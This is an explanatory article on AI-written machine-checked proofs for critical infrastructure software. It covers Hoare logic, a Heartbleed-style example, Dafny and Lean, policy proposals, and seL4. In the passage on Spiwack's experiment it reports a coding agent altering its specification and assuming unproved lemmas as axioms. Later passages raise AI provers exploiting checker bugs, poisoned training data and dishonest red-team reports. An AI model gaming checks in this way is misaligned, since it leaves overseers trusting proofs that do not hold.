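# AI-generated formal proofs for securing critical infrastructure software

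## What a machine-checked proof says about a program

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input and run that a model of the program covers. The proof is in a formal language, and a second program checks each step. Researchers have verified an operating system kernel and a C compiler this way. Kleppmann observed in *Prediction* (2025) that industry rarely uses the method, even for medical devices and aircraft, because writing the proofs requires doctoral-level training and a great deal of labour.

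Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are now making formal proofs easier to produce. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) traces a sharp improvement in their ability to write these proofs to the leading models of late 2025. Attackers can use software flaws to reach critical infrastructure, the systems that supply power, water, transport and communications. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws before anyone finds one.

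### Testing and proof

Programmers usually run a program on examples to convince themselves that it works. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, called this "testing by sampling". His university had a computer with a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Testing all 2^54 possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. Users relied on the circuit to get every one of them right, but it would perform almost none of them in its working life. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but never show their absence. He also noted that if each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with a probability of something like p^N. With a thousand components at 99.9% each, that probability is about 37%.

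Sampling has improved since then. Fuzzing, running a program on very many semi-random inputs to make it fail, finds real bugs in systems of millions of lines, and Donaldson moved from verification to fuzzing for that reason. Fuzzing still offers no guarantee, which matters most when an adversary supplies the inputs. A failure that random inputs would trigger once in a trillion trials is a small risk when inputs arrive by chance, but an attacker who has read the code can send the input that causes it deliberately.

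A proof about a program uses a variable to stand for any input, so it covers all inputs without testing samples. In the same way, the letters in (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² stand for any numbers, so one derivation holds for all of them.

### Hoare triples and loop invariants

The usual notation goes back to 1969, when Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, proposed axioms and rules for deriving facts about a program from its text. In its modern form a Hoare triple looks like this:

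{P} c {Q}

In the triple {P} c {Q}, c is a piece of program, and the precondition P and postcondition Q are logical statements about its variables. The triple means that if P is true when c starts, and c finishes, then Q is true at the end. An example is {x ≤ 9} x := x + 1 {x ≤ 10}. Hoare's rule for assignments reduces this to arithmetic by replacing x in the postcondition with its new value, x + 1. The result, x + 1 ≤ 10, must follow from the precondition, and it does for every x.

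Because of the clause "and c finishes", a theorem can be true of a program that runs for ever. Hoare's example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, and he proved in twelve lines that at the end x equals the remainder plus y times the quotient. If y = 0, the program subtracts zero for ever, but the theorem is still true because it only describes the final state, and the program never reaches one. Ruling out such cases requires a separate argument, usually that some quantity shrinks on every pass of the loop and cannot shrink indefinitely.

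A proof about a loop also needs a loop invariant, since the number of passes may depend on the input. A loop invariant is a statement that is true before the first pass and that every pass preserves. By induction, it holds after any number of passes. When the loop stops, the prover can use both the invariant and the fact that the loop's condition is now false.

### A packet with a length field

Suppose a network packet sits in an array p of n bytes. Its first two bytes give the length of a message, and the message itself starts at p[2]. The following function copies the message into a second array, out:

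```
len := 256 * p[0] + p[1]
i := 0
while i < len:
    out[i] := p[2 + i]
    i := i + 1
```

The sender fills in the length field, so len can be any number from 0 to 65,535, whatever the packet really contains.

The precondition P is that p has exactly n bytes, that n ≥ 2, and that out has room for 65,535 bytes and does not overlap p. The property to prove is memory safety, which means that the program never reads or writes outside the memory it is entitled to use. Here, every read of p[k] must have 0 ≤ k < n, and every write to out[k] must have 0 ≤ k < 65,535. A postcondition describes only the final state, so a verifier attaches these bounds to each read and write as conditions that must be proved to hold just before it happens.

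The natural invariant is 0 ≤ i ≤ len. It holds at the start, where i = 0, and each pass preserves it, because i rises by one only when i < len. The writes are safe, since i < len ≤ 65,535. The read of p[2 + i] requires 2 + i < n, which does not follow from the available facts, i < len and n ≥ 2, because nothing connects len to n. Adding 2 + len ≤ n to the invariant does not help, because the sender chose len and the condition may not hold before the first pass. No proof can succeed, because the claim is false. If a three-byte packet has a length field of 65,535, the second pass reads p[3], which lies outside the packet.

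Now insert a check just before the loop:

```
if 2 + len > n: return
```

Any run that reaches the loop has 2 + len ≤ n, so the stronger invariant, 0 ≤ i ≤ len and 2 + len ≤ n, holds at the start. No pass changes len or n, so every pass preserves it. Inside the loop i < len, so 2 + i < 2 + len ≤ n, and the read is safe for a packet of any length. The quantity len − i falls by one on each pass and the loop ends when it reaches zero, so the function finishes on every packet.

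Memory safety is a weak property, since even a function that discarded every packet would have it. Functional correctness means that a program does exactly what its specification describes. Proving it requires another clause in the invariant: out[j] = p[2 + j] for every j < i. When the loop exits, i = len, so the clause implies that the function has copied the whole message.

The arithmetic also depends on the unstated assumption that 2 + len does not overflow. If a machine stored the sum in 16 bits, 2 + 65,535 would wrap around to 1 and the malicious packet would pass the check. Hoare listed three treatments of overflow as alternative axioms, and warned that a proved property might not hold on an implementation that violates the chosen axiom.

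The example is a simplified version of Heartbleed, a flaw that came to light in 2014 in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet connections. *BF Specification of CVE-2014-0160 Heartbleed*, from the US standards agency NIST, gives the missing condition as 1 + 2 + payload + 16 ≤ record length. Without this check, OpenSSL passed the sender's claimed payload length to the C copying function memcpy, and each attack could read up to 64 kilobytes of neighbouring memory. The repair added the check (Langley, *Add heartbeat extension bounds check*, 2014). Leonardo de Moura, the creator of the Lean proof assistant, notes in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that the flaw had survived two years of code review.

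### What a person has to read

A verification consists of a program, a specification, a proof and a checker. In the packet example, the specification is the precondition, the bounds on reads and writes, and any postcondition. The proof is the invariant with its inequalities. The checker is the software that confirms each step of the proof follows from the rules.

A person must read the specification and every definition it relies on, because no checker can detect that a precise statement describes the wrong thing, but nobody has to read the proof. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) makes this a rule for a hardware project with proofs in Lean. The human reviewer reads no proofs and confirms only that each one passed the checker and that the statement is the intended one. Experts can examine the checker once on everyone's behalf if it is small. De Moura says it should be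 a few thousand lines, with independent reimplementations as a cross-check.

People can rely on a proved property without reading the program, but few specifications cover everything they care about. In *Are we formal proofs yet?*, Spiwack (2026) had a coding agent write and verify a small SAT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true. He still had to read the code closely because his specification did not constrain the algorithm and the agent tended to write slow code.

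His agent also altered the specification and assumed lemmas as axioms instead of proving them. A checker accepts a proof that rests on an invented axiom because the conclusion follows from it. For this reason, the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately misleading ones. It recommends listing the axioms behind each theorem and checking that only Lean's three standard ones appear. In high-risk cases, the user writes the theorem statement separately in a trusted environment, and a tool compares it with the statement the submitted proof establishes.

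### Two ways of writing proofs

In the interactive style, the author states a theorem in a proof assistant such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, then issues commands called tactics. Each tactic reduces the current goal to simpler ones, and the assistant displays what remains to be proved. For the packet loop, one tactic would begin an induction over the passes and another would prove the inequalities. This style can express any argument, but Donaldson notes that the author has to spell out a very elaborate argument without knowing how far off the end is.

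The other style puts the specification and the invariants into the program text as annotations. A tool turns the annotated program into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that automatically searches for proofs of formulas about arithmetic, arrays and the like. Dafny does this for its own programming language, Verus for Rust and SPARK for a subset of Ada. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) notes that Verus specifications do not appear in the compiled program.

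An example on the Dafny project's website shows how the programmer and the solver share the work of a proof. A loop computes the integer square root of N by increasing r from 0 while (r + 1)² ≤ N, and the postcondition is r² ≤ N < (r + 1)². The second inequality follows from the loop's exit condition. Dafny's solver, Z3, cannot prove the first until the programmer adds one line, the invariant r² ≤ N, and then it finishes the proof without further help. A user cannot tell from the failure itself whether the program is wrong, the specification is wrong or an annotation is missing.

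Language models can supply those missing lines. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026) applied Anthropic's Claude models to 37 complex algorithms, mostly on graphs. A person approved each specification, and a tool then locked it and every definition it depended on. The model proposed invariants, tested them on random runs and then built the proof. Many verifications took a few hours to a few days.

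With a solver, renaming a variable or reordering assertions can make a previously successful proof time out, and Donaldson cites Amazon engineers for whom this brittleness eventually delayed deployments. The user must also trust more software. *AlgoVeri* (2026) points out that Dafny's automation has a large trusted base, meaning everything that must be correct for a proof to mean what it appears to mean, whereas Lean relies on a small checker.

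That benchmark sets the same 77 tasks in several languages, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved 40.3% of them in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean. Lean's low figure reflects how the model worked as well as the language. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) reached 62.3% in Lean with a purpose-built search system, although the comparison did not control for computing effort.

### Finding a proof and checking one

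Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no general procedure can decide whether a given statement has a proof. Even where a proof exists, someone has to invent the invariant and the intermediate lemmas, and most guesses fail. Checking a finished proof requires no invention, because the checker only compares each step with a fixed list of rules. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) liken a finished proof to a certificate in cryptography because any process may produce it and a small program verifies it.

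A proof checker is sound if every statement whose proof it accepts follows from the axioms. A sound checker rejects every invalid proof, whether it was written by a careless student, a dishonest contractor or a language model that invents lemmas. A rejected proof wastes time and computing power but does no other harm. This guarantee holds only if the checker is in fact sound. *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), in the Lean Language Reference, records the repair in July 2026 of a flaw that let a malicious program get any theorem accepted.

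This suits language models well. A proof agent is a model that writes proof text, reads the checker's errors and tries again in a loop. In *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a compiler researcher recounts how an agent wrote 7,800 lines of Rocq proof in about four days, while a comparable proof by hand had taken several months. But Spiwack guessed that his agent's proofs cost about a hundred times as much to generate as the program they were about.

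### "Secure against attackers of any skill"

According to the theorem about the repaired packet function, every run of the function in the model is memory-safe for every input x that satisfies P. An attacker can affect the function only by choosing x. The theorem covers every such input, whether a novice or an expert chooses it, so in this limited sense the function is secure against attackers of any skill, including future AI systems.

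The proof still depends on assumptions. The caller must pass the true value of n, and no other part of the program may free the packet's memory during the copy. The compiler must preserve the meaning of the code, and the processor must execute it as the model describes. Hoare foresaw proofs about the compiler and the hardware too, which would leave only the reliability of the electronics in doubt. *SWE-Proof* (2026) treats explicit assumptions of this kind as normal for verified kernels and compilers.

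The theorem also covers only the property stated in it. Encryption code can be memory-safe and still take slightly longer for some secret keys than for others, so an observer who times it can learn something about the key. The secrecy of an encrypted message usually depends on a limit on how much computation an attacker can do, so a theorem about secrecy does have to include an assumption about the attacker's abilities. A competent attacker facing the repaired packet function would look for a caller that passes the wrong n rather than tamper with the length field.

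## The proposals to harden infrastructure with AI-written proofs

Since 2023, researchers, companies and government agencies have proposed using AI-written proofs to protect the software that society depends on. Most argue that AI has made software flaws easy to find and exploit, and that patching them one at a time is too slow. A proof, they say, rules out a whole class of flaws at once, and AI can now do the work that kept proofs rare. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) opens with a version of this argument.

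The claims about attackers, patching and labour are empirical. The claim about proofs is mathematical as long as it concerns a program in a model, but whether proofs protect a working hospital or power station is also an empirical question.

### The case against patching

There is good evidence that AI can find flaws with little effort. In early 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Firefox's developer, Mozilla, rated 14 of them high-severity. A later model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to that machine. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), cites both examples. Nora Ammann, who directs the programme behind the call, writes in SoTA Letters' *From Patching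 Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) that the method was a short script that prompted the model to read each file, find something exploitable and check that it worked.

Defenders can run the same script. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* (2026), from the formal-methods company Galois, reports that Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in one month with AI help, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Galois finds this alarming because an attacker needs only one usable bug. If 20 bugs remain and an attacker has an independent 10% chance of finding each, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Fixing half the bugs lowers it only to about 65%. Real attacks often need to chain several flaws, so Ammann still wants defenders to fix as many as they can.

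The Firefox figure is also ambiguous, because AI may keep finding hundreds of bugs a month or Mozilla may be clearing a finite backlog. If new findings fell steadily towards zero, the case against patching would weaken, though nobody could tell from the search alone whether any bugs remained.

Slow patch installation is a more certain problem for infrastructure. At a 2025 conference covered in CyberScoop's *DARPA believes AI Cyber Challenge could upend patching* (2025), a US health research official said hospitals take an average of 491 days to install a patch after its release. Another official said the country's 300,000 traffic signals run on old firmware from dozens of vendors. US policy still relies on patching. In July 2026 the White House launched a clearinghouse for sharing and patching flaws that AI discovers, as Hale reported in *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse*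 (2026). Verified software would face the same installation delays, but operators should need to replace it less often.

### What proof can remove

The best-known practical evidence comes from HACMS, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Hired attackers quickly took control of the computers on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter. Researchers then rebuilt the software using formal methods, and the attackers failed to break in during six weeks of trying. They failed again when DARPA gave them access to the camera system, according to DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025). The test does not isolate the effect of proof, because the researchers also divided the software into partitions, which would have slowed an attacker even without proofs.

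ARIA limits its claim to what it calls pure cyber, meaning attacks that work by sending data to code running on hardware. This excludes attacks that rely on tricked employees, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers or physical side channels such as power consumption. ARIA attributes 30–40% of the total cost of cyberattacks to pure cyber, so most of the cost would remain even if software were flawless.

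*AI is making software harder to secure* (2026), by Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification, gives examples of security failures from a single week. The password manager Bitwarden shipped a backdoor that came from a compromised dependency. KelpDAO, a cryptocurrency project, lost $292 million after attackers compromised its single outside verifier, which signed a forged message. KelpDAO's code ran as written. The company argues that writing a specification makes developers state assumptions such as their trust in a single verifier. That may be true, but KelpDAO would still have had to act on the specification by adding a second verifier.

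### The economics

Kleppmann argues that proofs are rare because, for most systems, proving that there are no bugs costs more than the bugs are expected to cost. The seL4 operating system kernel took about half a person-day of proof work per line of code. Developers also have little reason to pay for proofs, because the users bear the cost of the bugs. His reasoning implies that a developer gains from a proof only if C < s × L, where C is the cost of the proof, L is the expected loss from the bugs it would remove, and s is the developer's share of that loss.

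Language models lower the cost of writing proofs. In a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications, cited by ARIA, off-the-shelf models produced verified programs for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that agents had written over three million lines of checked proof about the messaging app Signal by November 2026. Cheaper attacks also raise the losses that proofs could prevent. Neither change affects the share of those losses that a program's maintainers bear, which is a reason to spend public money on proofs about free software that volunteers maintain.

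### From controlling AI to securing software

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), an early and much more ambitious version of the proposal, aimed to control artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's. It built on proof-carrying code, a 1990s idea in which a program comes with a proof that it obeys certain rules, and the receiving machine checks the proof before running the program. Tegmark and Omohundro would build this check into hardware, so that an AI chip would not run any program without a valid proof. They would start with nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then move on to the chips that run AI. They listed cybersecurity and critical infrastructure among the easier problems worth solving along the way.

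Some proponents argue that proving systems safe is the only path to controllable AI. A computer has finitely many states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, some run of the machine violates the property, and a capable enough attacker may find it. This is right for a fixed model of the machine, but failing to find a proof doesn't establish that none exists. A system with a proof can also fail in ways the model leaves out.

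Tegmark and Omohundro thought some specifications would be easy to write, such as one stating that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. But one of their own examples shows that meeting such a specification can guarantee little. They write that for 15 years the code that prevented an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000. A lock proven to open only for the correct code would still have opened for anyone who typed eight zeros.

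ARIA's £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme also began with a broader aim, to demonstrate AI with safety guarantees in physical systems, but moved its focus to cybersecurity after AI advanced faster than it had projected. Its £20 million call for proposals pays teams to build security components with machine-checked proofs in eight-week sprints. A team spends six weeks building a component and verifying it against a stated specification and threat model (a description of what the attacker can do). An independent red team with access to all of this work then spends a week trying to break the component. In the last week, the builders study the results and choose the next target.

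ARIA pays for the attacks because a specification may be incomplete and a threat model may omit real routes of attack. It also requires teams to publish their specifications and proofs. By October 2026, it was funding eight projects, on subjects from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices.

### Old code or new code

In *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura plans to verify existing code first and then rebuild the main layers of software in Lean, with proofs from the start. The first phase includes Signal Shot, which slides from Lean's developers describe as a joint project with Signal and Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation to verify Signal's protocol and its existing Rust code.

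DARPA is retrofitting military systems, beginning with the MQ-9 Reaper drone. According to MilitarySpot's *DARPA Calls on Industry to Assist With DOD Cybersecurity*, a red team assesses each system, engineers retrofit it using formal methods, and a red team attacks it again. DARPA's own history is a reason for caution, because the agency credits the recent progress of formal methods partly to a decision to stop trying to verify existing programs and instead develop code and proof together. In HACMS, researchers rewrote about 80,000 of the 100,000 lines of code on a small quadcopter before moving on to the helicopter. Programmers seldom wrote old code with proofs in mind, so the invariants needed to verify it may be complicated, undocumented or false.

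For critical infrastructure, ARIA favours leaving the old system unchanged and putting a verified component in front of it, such as a network gateway or a remote-access system. Operators can add one without redesigning a plant that has to keep running. An attacker can still reach the old code by bypassing the component, for example from inside the network, or by sending a harmful message that the component's rules allow.

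### Full correctness or no memory errors

In *The Great Refactor* (2025), written for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, Bradley and Sastry propose using AI to translate open-source libraries from C and C++ into Rust. Rust's compiler rejects most programs that could misuse memory, but it does not prove that a program is correct. They want $100 million to secure 100 million lines of code before 2030. They estimate that memory errors cause about 70% of the vulnerabilities in C and C++ code, and cite Android, where the share of vulnerabilities due to memory errors fell from 76% to 24% in six years.

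DARPA is paying for research on the same kind of translation, from C to Rust. The programme's manager, Dan Wallach, describes chatbots' translations as "often very good, but not always" in ITPro's *DARPA wants to accelerate translation of C code to Rust*.

Rust does not guarantee memory safety in code that programmers mark as "unsafe", where they take over responsibility for its use of memory. Lean's developers attribute about two-thirds of vulnerabilities in Rust software to such code. A translated library may also behave differently from the original even if it is memory-safe. Bradley and Sastry would use tests, AI-assisted fuzzing and expert review to look for these differences, and leave formal verification for later.

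De Moura wants to prove much stronger properties, such as that a crash cannot corrupt a database or that the running time of encryption code does not depend on the secret key. Galois wants proofs that critical components behave exactly as intended. Each such program needs its own specification, whereas a rule against memory errors is the same for every program. As proofs take less effort to produce, writing specifications becomes a larger share of the work. This is a reason to use general rules for large amounts of old code and detailed specifications for a few important components.

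### Where to begin

| Proposal | Main targets | Means |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark and Omohundro | Nuclear weapons, biological laboratories, then AI chips | Hardware that runs only programs with valid proofs |
| DARPA | Military systems, through kernels and parsers | Formal methods for old and new code, with red-team tests |
| Bradley and Sastry | Parsers, network protocols, system utilities | AI translation into Rust |
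| De Moura | Cryptography, core libraries, databases, parsers, compilers | Proofs in Lean about existing code, then new code in Lean |
| Galois | Memory isolation, access control, cryptographic boundaries, AI infrastructure | Measuring AI provers, honing the tools, then protecting real systems |
| ARIA | Network boundaries, widely shared software, AI servers, proof checkers | Eight-week sprints with an independent red team |

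These choices reflect different ideas about how attacks spread. A verified kernel can confine an intruder to one part of a machine, and engineers can then analyse the other parts separately. De Moura gives priority to cryptography because all other software relies on it. Parsers, which turn incoming data into structures a program can use, are often the first code to handle an attacker's input. DARPA links them to roughly 80% of the vulnerabilities in the main public catalogue. That figure overlaps with the 70% for memory errors, since a C parser that reads past the end of a packet counts towards both. Both figures count flaws, only some of which attackers exploit.

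### Why nobody has to trust the prover

All the proposals that involve proofs depend on the claim that a sound checker lets people use a proof without trusting the AI that wrote it, even if the AI was trying to deceive them. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore let AI write the code and the proof, "but not the proof-checker". They mention a checker for the Metamath language that is only 300 lines of Python.

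Relying on AI-written proofs means trusting the checker that verifies them, so it matters who controls the checker. De Moura sees a conflict of interest if one company supplies both the AI and the verification. In *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026), he said that by October 2026 two of Lean's independent checkers had themselves been verified.

ARIA expects AI to strain proof checkers more than human authors did. A prover that keeps trying until the checker accepts a proof is also searching for bugs in the checker. It can exploit one without intending to, because an invalid proof that passes gets the same result as a valid one.

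### What agents do besides proving

In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a simple division of labour in which a person writes the specification, an AI writes the program and the proof, and a small checker accepts or rejects the proof. The proof agents in use in 2026 can also read code, edit files, draft definitions, run tools and report on their progress. The checker protects users from a bad proof but does not cover this other work.

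Kleppmann expects AI agents to help write specifications by translating between ordinary and formal language, and considers the risk of losing subtleties manageable. De Moura suggests that AI could explain formal specifications to people who cannot read them. But the specification is the one part that a proof checker cannot judge, so someone who approves it because of an AI's explanation is trusting the AI to be right about it.

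An agent may also write the formal model of the program. If that model is wrong, a theorem proved about it may be false of the software. When the agent writes the software as well, it chooses any behaviour that the specification leaves open. De Moura warns that an attacker who poisons an AI model's training data could plant subtle flaws in the code the model writes. A proof would expose such a flaw only if the flaw violated a stated property.

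Red-teaming also depends on trust, and ARIA expects its red team to use AI. If an agent finds a way in, the builders can confirm it by repeating the attack, but they have no equivalent check on a report that it found nothing, because a careless or dishonest agent could have written the same report.

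## The seL4 kernel and the CompCert compiler, verified by hand

Most of the evidence that formal verification works on real software predates AI-written proofs. Much of it comes from seL4, an operating system kernel that researchers in Australia first verified in 2009, and CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France verified in the same decade. Both groups wrote their proofs by hand, using the proof assistants Isabelle for seL4 and Rocq for CompCert.

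### Isolation and the microkernel

An operating system kernel runs in the processor's most privileged mode, with unlimited access to memory and devices. Linux runs millions of lines of code in this mode, including device drivers, file systems and network code, and an attacker who exploits a bug in any of them may gain control of the whole machine. A microkernel includes only the mechanisms that need this privilege, such as switching between programs, separating their memory, passing messages and controlling access. Drivers and file systems run outside the kernel as ordinary programs.

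On seL4, a program can affect things outside its own memory only through capabilities. A capability is a token, held by the kernel, that refers to an object and grants a set of rights over it. Suppose a camera driver's only outside capability lets it send messages to a navigation program. An attacker who takes over the driver cannot read the encryption keys or command the motors, but can send false images, so the navigation program still has to check what it receives.

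Every boundary of this kind depends on the kernel, so a single bug in how it handles capabilities could remove them all. The kernel is therefore the natural part of a system to verify first, and seL4 has only about 8,700 lines of C.

### From specification to C code

In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) connected three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification, 4,900 lines of Isabelle, defines what each request to the kernel does. The executable specification adds the algorithms and data structures. The team wrote it as a prototype in the programming language Haskell, and a tool translated the prototype into 13,000 lines of Isabelle. The third description is the C code, which programmers wrote by hand for speed. Another tool translated it into Isabelle using a formal model of C.

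The scheduler, which chooses the program that runs next, shows how the layers differ. In the abstract specification, it may choose any program that is ready to run, or leave the processor idle. In the executable specification, it searches queues from the highest priority to the lowest and takes the first program that is ready. The C code performs that search with pointers and linked lists.

A refinement proof shows that a more abstract description allows every behaviour of a more concrete one. If beh(X) is the set of possible behaviours of X, the team proved two theorems:

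beh(executable specification) ⊆ beh(abstract specification)

beh(C code) ⊆ beh(executable specification)

Together they imply that every behaviour of the C code is one that the abstract specification allows.

To prove each theorem, the team defined a relation R between concrete and abstract states. They then had to show that whenever R relates a concrete state s to an abstract state σ, and the concrete system can step from s to s′, the abstract system can step from σ to some σ′ such that R relates s′ to σ′. By induction, the abstract system can then match a concrete run of any length. For the scheduler, R links the queues to the abstract set of ready programs. The team had to show that any program the C code picks from a queue belongs to that set, so the abstract scheduler could have picked it too.

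The team spent most of its effort proving more than 150 invariants. For instance, before the kernel reuses a block of memory, nothing may still refer to the object previously stored there. The C code checks this with one quick pointer comparison, and a chain of invariants about the whole kernel shows that the comparison is enough.

The model lets user programs make any change to memory they can access, so the theorem covers hostile programs as well as faulty ones. The theorem implies that no request can crash the kernel, trap it in an infinite loop or overflow one of its buffers, if the proof's assumptions hold. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the kernel could still contain any mistake in the specification, but they argue that the specification is easier to analyse because it is about a third the size of the C code in comparable notation and uses simpler concepts.

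### Integrity, confidentiality and machine code

The 2009 theorem did not establish that the specified kernel was secure. A specification could mistakenly allow a program to gain access to another program's memory through a sequence of legitimate requests, so the researchers went on to prove security properties of the specification itself.

The integrity theorem starts from a policy that lists what each component may do to the others. It guarantees that no component can change data, or acquire authority, beyond what the policy allows. Designers can therefore limit the damage from software that nobody could verify. *seL4 enforces integrity* describes this use, with a copy of Linux running as one component.

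Confidentiality means that a component cannot learn about another component without permission, even by inference. Ordinary refinement does not guarantee this. For example, the abstract scheduler may pick any ready program, so a C scheduler could pick program A when a secret bit is 0 and program B when it is 1, and still satisfy the refinement theorem. Anyone who could see which program ran would learn the bit.

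The confidentiality proof therefore came with restrictions. According to slides from NICTA (2013), the institute where the researchers worked, devices could not access memory directly, device interrupts were not delivered, and communication channels between partitions were fixed. The proof also required a schedule that was compiled into the kernel and could not be changed while the system ran. In June 2026 Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by members of the seL4 team, announced a verified change that lets a system switch between prepared schedules, for example after startup.

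The binary proof removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. An automatic tool compares the compiled kernel with the formal meaning of its C code, using machine-code semantics, a mathematical model of what each processor instruction does. Developers can keep using GCC, an ordinary compiler, because the comparison should fail if GCC has translated the kernel wrongly. The researchers first did this for 32-bit Arm processors, and *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (Heiser, 2021) announced the same result for 64-bit RISC-V.

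An operator has to check which of these proofs apply to their machine. seL4's *Verified Configurations* lists functional correctness for 64-bit Intel processors but none of the security theorems. Proofcraft completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm only in August 2026. In June 2026, it finished the functional correctness proof, on RISC-V, for a version of seL4 that runs critical and less critical real-time tasks on one processor. A single kernel running across several processor cores is still unverified.

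### What the figures count

Published figures for the size of the 2009 proof and the effort it took differ because they cover different parts of the work. *Proof Statistics*, from Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, gives some of the broader totals.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 8,700 lines of C | The whole kernel, including 1,200 lines of start-up code outside the proof | Klein and colleagues |
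| 7,500 lines of C | The code that the proof covers | Trustworthy Systems |
| 165,000 lines of Isabelle | The two refinement proofs | Klein and colleagues |
| 200,000 lines of Isabelle | Those proofs plus frameworks, libraries and generated proofs | Klein and colleagues |
| 11 person-years | Proof work specific to seL4 | Klein and colleagues |
| 20 person-years | That work plus 9 person-years on general tools and libraries | Klein and colleagues |
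| 25 person-years | Design, documentation, programming and verification | Trustworthy Systems |

Kleppmann's figure of half a person-day per line matches the 20-year total, so the work specific to seL4 took a little over half that time per line. Designing and programming the kernel took only 2.2 person-years. *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, reports that the proofs grew to more than 600,000 lines as the developers added features and theorems.

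Comparisons with conventional security certification are less reliable. Klein and colleagues used an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 per line of code, or $87 million for seL4. Trustworthy Systems gives $1,000 per line for the same level of certification, or $8.7 million. In slides from 2009, Heiser put the cost of the verification project at $6 million, about 7% of the first estimate and 69% of the second.

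Testing and student projects had uncovered 16 defects in the kernel's C code before its verification began in earnest, and verification uncovered another 144. Many were typos or misreadings of the specification, but some could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. In one case, the interrupt controller returned 0xFF when no interrupt was active, but one part of the code checked for zero instead.

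Changing verified code can also take a lot of work. Adding a request that combined several existing ones took a day to program and less than a week to verify. Another feature, a single-use permission to reply to a message, affected less than 5% of the code but broke invariants throughout the kernel. Repairing the proof took about a person-year. Infrastructure software may stay in service for decades, so the work of maintaining a proof could matter as much as the work of producing the first version.

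### What seL4 assumes

The developers list their assumptions in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*:

- The hand-written assembly code is correct. On Arm this is about 340 lines, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel.
- The hardware works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches and its store of recent address translations correctly.
- The start-up code loads the kernel and brings it into a valid initial state.
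- The developers identified every condition needed for the kernel's own memory accesses to behave as the model describes. The proof assistant does not force this list to be complete.
- Devices that can write to memory directly are absent or behave properly. Otherwise, a faulty network card could overwrite the kernel.
- For confidentiality only, the model includes every channel through which information can leak.

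They also assume that the logic is consistent and that Isabelle checked the proof correctly, but consider errors there much less likely.

The developers know that the last assumption in the list is false, because the model does not include time. If one program fills a shared cache, another program's memory accesses become slower. A malicious program can use this to send a secret to a cooperating program that the policy forbids it to contact, by choosing which parts of the cache to use. The confidentiality theorem is still true of the model, but it doesn't rule out this leak on a real processor.

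Closing such channels requires hardware that lets the kernel clear or divide every shared component that affects timing. Sison (2026) reports in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that the Intel-type and Arm processors his group studied lacked some of the necessary instructions. The group has since worked with ETH Zürich on a RISC-V design that has them. The group is still working on its proof that seL4 prevents timing leaks on suitable hardware.

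Sison also points out that nobody has yet proved that the abstract specification satisfies all the statements that the reference manual implies. Someone verifying a program that runs on seL4 needs precise statements about what each request to the kernel does, and would naturally take them from the manual. Requests that wait for another program to act are especially difficult, because any number of unrelated events may happen before they finish.

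The kernel's record nevertheless supports the proof. The seL4 project reports that more than 15 years of testing and use have revealed no functional correctness defects in the verified code. Over the same period, people found small defects in every kind of unverified code, including start-up code, and in assumptions about the hardware and compiler. A functional correctness defect is a departure from the specification, so the record would not include cases where the specification itself was a poor choice.

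### The HACMS aircraft

DARPA's HACMS programme tested seL4's isolation in practice on a rebuilt quadcopter and Little Bird helicopter, the latter of which can fly with or without a pilot. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes a threat model in which attackers had no physical access but knew everything about the design, including the source code. The programme focused on remote attacks because one attacker can use them against many vehicles at once.

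The original aircraft were easy to attack. The red team connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew it themselves. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) describes another route, through the Wi-Fi connection to the camera software and from there to the drone's encryption keys. On the original Little Bird, the red team gained enough control to crash the helicopter or send it anywhere they chose.

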